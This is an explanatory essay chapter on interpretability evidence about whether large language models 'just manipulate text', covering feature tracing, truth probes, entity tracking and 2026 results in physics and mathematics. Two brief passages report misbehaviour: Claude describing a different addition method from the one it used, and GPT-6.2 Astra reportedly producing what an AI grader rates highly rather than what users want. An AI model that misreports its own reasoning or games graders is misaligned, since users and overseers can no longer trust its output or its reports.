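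In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model read a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for capitals to activate others that made "Austin" more likely as the next word. A weaker path also ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut while also combining the two facts.

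They tested the middle step by replacing the Texas features with features for other places, leaving the text unchanged. The model answered "Sacramento" with California's features, "Atlanta" with Georgia's, and even "Constantinople" with the Byzantine Empire's. A fixed link between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers. This is among the best evidence that a large language model uses information about the world, because changing the place inside the model changed its answer to the matching capital.

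The evidence also covers only a small part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those examples, the method captures only some of the computation. It traces features through a more readable substitute for parts of the model, and the substitute leaves some of each internal state unexplained. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why.

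Models do not always combine facts this way. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on similar questions and found that the evidence for the first step was often strong, but the evidence for the second was weaker and depended heavily on the kind of fact. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts, with each fact in a separate document. The models could combine the two facts when they wrote out the middle step, but did no better than chance when they didn't. When one of the facts was real and already familiar, they had some success without writing out the step. As with the reversal curse, a model seems to make much better use of a new fact if it can connect it to something it has already learned.

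### True, false and not

Many researchers have looked for a direction that represents truth, as they have for dates and plausibility. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as cities and chemical elements, and the probes classified statements on new subjects fairly well. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on negated statements. A probe that detects truth should label "Paris is not in France" as false, but accuracy on the negated statements fell to around chance.

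A later explanation, by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler in 2024, resembles the one for the failed probes in Othello-GPT. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. They found that the relevant part of a model's state looks roughly like

τ × g + τ × p × q

where g and q are two fixed directions. In ordinary statements, p is always +1, so both terms rise and fall with truth, and a probe trained on them will rely on both. In negated statements the second term changes sign and works against the first. If the two are about equally strong, they cancel out and the probe has to guess. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe pick out g alone, and probes of this kind classified new statements much better, including negated ones.

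Levinstein and Herrmann's result is therefore strong evidence against the early probes, but not against the idea that models encode truth. Laubrock's probes also recovered the truth of negated statements almost perfectly. A more basic problem, which Levinstein and Herrmann also raised, is that most true statements in these collections are also widely believed, so a probe might find what people tend to say is true rather than what is true. The two would differ in Williams's Warsaw example.

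The evidence that models use this information varies by model. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that moving Llama 2's internal state along a truth direction could make the model label a false statement as true. But several of Laubrock's base models made little use of the same information.

### Mechanisms that pull in different directions

Parts of a model may work against a mechanism that researchers have found in it. Some of the eight neurons that adjust the verb in Yao and colleagues' circuit lower the score of the correct form. They are too weak to change most answers, but someone who studied only these neurons would get a misleading picture of the model.

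Lindsey and colleagues found a more consequential conflict in Claude 3.5 Haiku, between recognizing a name and recalling facts about the person. When someone asks the model a question, features that lead it to answer "I don't know" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This works well if the model has also learned the answer. But when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model could not recall a correct title.

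A model's description of its own method can also differ from the one it used. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path to estimate the size of the total and another to work out its last digit, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had learned from text both how to add and how people explain addition.

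## What "just manipulating text" leaves open as systems grow more capable

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another, both the sum and the description were text. So was everything ELIZA printed. "Just manipulating text" is true of both systems, so it can't explain how they differ. To find out what the phrase does settle, we can give six kinds of system the same request, worded so that even a base model can continue it:

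> The peach is in Box 1 and the jar is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Move the jar from Box 2 to Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The right continuation is "watch and the jar".

### Stored replies, keywords and word counts

The simplest system looks up its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. It repeats this each time the user replies, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far.

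This machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, could print "watch and the jar", but only because a programmer had worked out the answer in advance. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Blockhead stores text and compares strings of characters, so "just manipulating text" describes it completely, and we can correctly infer that no part of it keeps track of the jar.

"Just manipulating text" is also a complete description of what ELIZA does with its stored keywords and templates. The request contains none of the keywords in the DOCTOR script, so the program might print "Please go on", as it would if the peach were still in the box.

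A model that counts word sequences might store how often each word followed each run of four words in a large collection of text. After "Box 1 contains the", it picks a frequent next word, perhaps "following". It treats every story that ends in these four words alike, because the instructions lie outside its window. A longer window wouldn't help much, since this exact story has probably never occurred before. So it's correct to say this model is "just manipulating text", if that means it makes no use of what happened to the boxes.

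### A base model and its "remove" tag

A base model stores only weights, which it uses to compute an internal state for each token. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined these states in three models solving box problems like this one. They first tested whether CodeLlama 13B keeps a running record of all the boxes, as Othello-GPT does of its board.

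They trained probes on the model's state at the final "the". Probes trained to identify which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects the story had mentioned, where chance was about 12%. Probes trained to identify whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. So the model seems to gather the relevant facts once the question has named a box, rather than keep track of every box. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the story names every object that moves, so the model can look back for the names. In Othello, by contrast, discs change colour without any mention in the list of moves.

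The model handles "Remove the peach from Box 1" by marking the word "peach" with a signal that later makes "peach" a less likely answer. When the researchers erased this signal, the model listed the removed object again. But the signal that affects the answer is attached only to the object, not to the object and its box together, so removing something from one box removes it from the whole story. That always works in the standard test, where each object is in only one place. Tang and colleagues predicted it would fail in three new situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

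| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The story removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the story removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The story removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the signal corrected 66% of CodeLlama's failures in the first situation and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third, which also requires putting the instructions in order.

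Describing these models as "just manipulating text" correctly implies that they have never seen a box. But the description applies equally to a model that keeps a full record of the boxes, one that gathers facts at the end, and one that treats every removal as global. These methods give different answers for some stories, and researchers needed experiments to tell them apart.

Base models can still solve some of these problems despite the shortcut. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) found that models track entities better after training on computer code, perhaps because variables in code keep changing their values. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that language models can be more accurate than people at tracking objects in short stories with up to four objects and four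 places.

### Written steps and running code

A model post-trained to reason in steps can write out the contents of Box 1 after every instruction, listing first the peach, then the peach and the watch. Each list becomes part of its input, so it can read the latest one without going back through the whole story. Tang and colleagues think this helps because the signal linking an object to a particular box weakens as more instructions follow. This running text record does the same job as SHRDLU's table of blocks. "Just manipulating text" therefore doesn't rule out keeping track of a situation, since a model can do that by writing.

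An agent can write a short program with a list for each box, run it and receive the result as new input. The computer stores the lists in its memory and updates them. If the boxes were folders, the same kind of text could move real files. Unlike ELIZA's output, an agent's output can change things without anyone reading it. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. The writer could find no public instructions for this, but the agent read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games.

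"Just manipulating text" still describes the language model's part in this exchange, but not what the whole system now stores, what computes the answer, or what happens as a result.

### The redescription fallacy

Developers train language models to predict the next token, but concluding that the models do nothing else is the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner object that it treats the training target as a complete description of what the system does, and that it ignores post-training. The first mistake is like concluding from a teacher's grading only answers that the pupils do nothing but produce answers, when they may be calculating, guessing or copying from a neighbour.

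*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, 2024) adds that next-token prediction is too general to explain particular outputs. CodeLlama is predicting tokens both when it correctly leaves out the peach and when it wrongly leaves out the hat. The misplaced "remove" signal, not the training target, explains the error.

The training target still affects what a model learns. It probably explains why models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that the target also causes some planning failures. During training, a model predicts each step of a worked solution with all the earlier correct steps in its input. If those steps make the later ones easy, the model can reduce most of its loss without learning how to choose the first step, which may be the only one that requires looking ahead. The target makes some internal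 methods more likely than others, but researchers still have to find out which one a model has learned.

### Memorisation and interpolation

A better sceptical argument than the redescription fallacy is that a model's successes may depend on having seen similar examples. Block described a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but we can't judge his ability from his moves. A model trained on what experts have written might likewise be echoing them.

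The simplest worry is that a language model is a Blockhead, a machine that looks up its replies in stored conversations. Block accepted that his machine would need about 10^1500 of them, more than the number of particles in the universe. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, so the machine only had to be logically possible. But a real system's storage is limited. There are about 10^17 possible stories made of six instructions that each put a different one of 100 objects into one of seven boxes. The 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4 could hold fewer than a trillion of these stories, even if they contained nothing else, so a model that handles randomly chosen ones well can't be looking them up.

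A model also could not store all of its training text. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 trillion weights, it can memorise about 0.17 bits per training token, far too little to reproduce the text exactly. It could still memorise selected passages, especially those that occur often. Models also write text that isn't in their training data, but that alone is weak evidence of ability, since a program that picks words at random does the same.

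The more sophisticated form of the worry is that models only interpolate. On this view, they succeed on cases similar to many training examples but are unreliable when they extrapolate to cases with few or no similar examples. That would explain why small changes to familiar problems have often caused errors.

This is a serious objection, but its force depends on what counts as similar. Two box stories with different objects and different boxes share few of the words that matter. They are similar because both involve objects, places and changes of place, so a model that generalises from one to the other has to be sensitive to those relations. Interpolation of this kind therefore uses structure. The sceptic can fairly say that the structure may be incomplete, as in the example of the hat in the wrong box. People rarely write about removing something from a box it isn't in, so training did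 little to teach the model how to handle that case.

In a harder test, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had five models derive published physics results and work out what follows when the conditions change. Without tools, the models scored 49% to 68% on the published results and 19% to 74% on the changed problems. At least one model therefore did about 30 points worse on the changed problems, as the sceptic would expect, but the best score on those problems was higher than any model's score on the published results. The two sets contain different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models vary a great deal in how much they depend on familiar cases.

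### When training rewards results

When developers reward correct answers instead of matching text, the model writes its own attempts and a program scores them. In a common version, the strength and direction of each adjustment are

push = reward for this attempt − average reward

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the box problem, and two end with the right answer. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and those in the other six less likely, with a strength of 0.25. No one supplies the intermediate steps, so the model can learn a method that no person has written down. For an agent, the reward may depend on completing a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

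This removes one limit of text prediction, which rewards a model for repeating common mistakes. It also makes the system weaker evidence about what human text can teach, because the reward contains information that the text did not. Pretraining still matters, because the model must already succeed sometimes before this kind of training can help. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the rewards don't change the model. But many rounds of small improvements could make the model much better than it was at the start, and the final score doesn't show how much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and alignment together.

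Tools add information during use as well as in training. If an agent runs a simulation of air flowing over a plate, the result depends on the equations and the starting conditions, and it may not exist in any document. The agent receives the result as text, but no one wrote it. An error message from a failed program likewise contains information about that program that a collection of human writing can't provide.

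### Physics, proofs and judgement

Results from late 2026 are most useful here for ruling out some explanations of an agent's success. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers were unpublished and hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without. In several cases the researchers first marked it wrong, then found that the mistake was in the expert's solution, so the agent can't have copied the expected answer.

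Web access made only a small difference, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. But memorised or retrieved formulas were not enough for one problem, which adapts a published calculation about five-dimensional space to four dimensions. Two weaker agents used the published formulas unchanged and got it wrong, whereas Astra adapted them. Most of the problems extend known results with known methods, so solving them doesn't exclude interpolation in the broad sense. Some of the experts had also used AI tools on their problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out leaks.

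A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture goes further beyond the existing literature. The conjecture concerns formulas called polynomials whose inputs are 0s and 1s and whose output lies between 0 and 1. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the conjecture states that if the output varies by a fixed amount, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it. How substantial depends only on the polynomial's degree, the largest number of inputs it multiplies together, and not on the total number of inputs. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the problem in 2009. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, found a proof in three days.

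The proof can't have been a stored reply, because no one had proved the conjecture before. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that it builds on earlier mathematics, but its key step is a new inequality. Fluent style can't explain the success either, because Lean, the program that checked the proof, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones, whereas the judges who mistook ELIZA for a person were responding to how its replies sounded. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent versions of the checker accepted the final theorems. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture. Because a person also built the research system and chose the problem, the result provides little evidence about whether a model would have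 found the question by itself.

Models can also reach conclusions that most experts did not expect. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2, so a system that only repeated prevailing opinion would have given that answer.

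These successes do not show that the systems are equally good at everything experts do. According to One Useful Thing, Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are bad at switching to an easier related problem when the original is too hard, and when asked for new physics problems, they focus on details that people might find uninteresting.

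These are impressions, not measurements, but they count against the idea that a system that solves very hard problems must also do related work well. They don't support the claim that the models lack structure, or that they struggle because they lack contact with the physical world, since the work was done on a computer. A more likely explanation is that "find an interesting problem" is much harder to check automatically than "compute this number", so it is harder to reward in training.

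### LeCun's case for learning from more than language

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, accepts that language models are very good at code. But according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he thinks they will never lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs to develop an alternative.

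LeCun argues that text is much easier to predict than data from cameras and other sensors. The next token comes from a fixed list, and in code and mathematics the earlier tokens narrow the options a great deal. A driver can't predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and doesn't need to. LeCun therefore wants systems to learn from sensor data by predicting a simplified representation that leaves out such details, and to use those predictions to choose actions. He calls these systems world models, a term that can also refer more broadly to any internal representation that matches a domain. His claim is compatible with everything found inside Othello-GPT or Llama, because it concerns what language models lack for acting in the physical world.

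As evidence, he points out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). The comparison of hours is misleading because the teenager has already spent years seeing and moving. But those years also support his argument, since little of what people learn in them comes from language.

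Recent robotics results are evidence against LeCun's view that language models are the wrong starting point for dealing with the physical world. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a system controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 also did better than most systems built specifically for robots. These results aren't evidence that language is enough, because Fable 5.2 was working from images.
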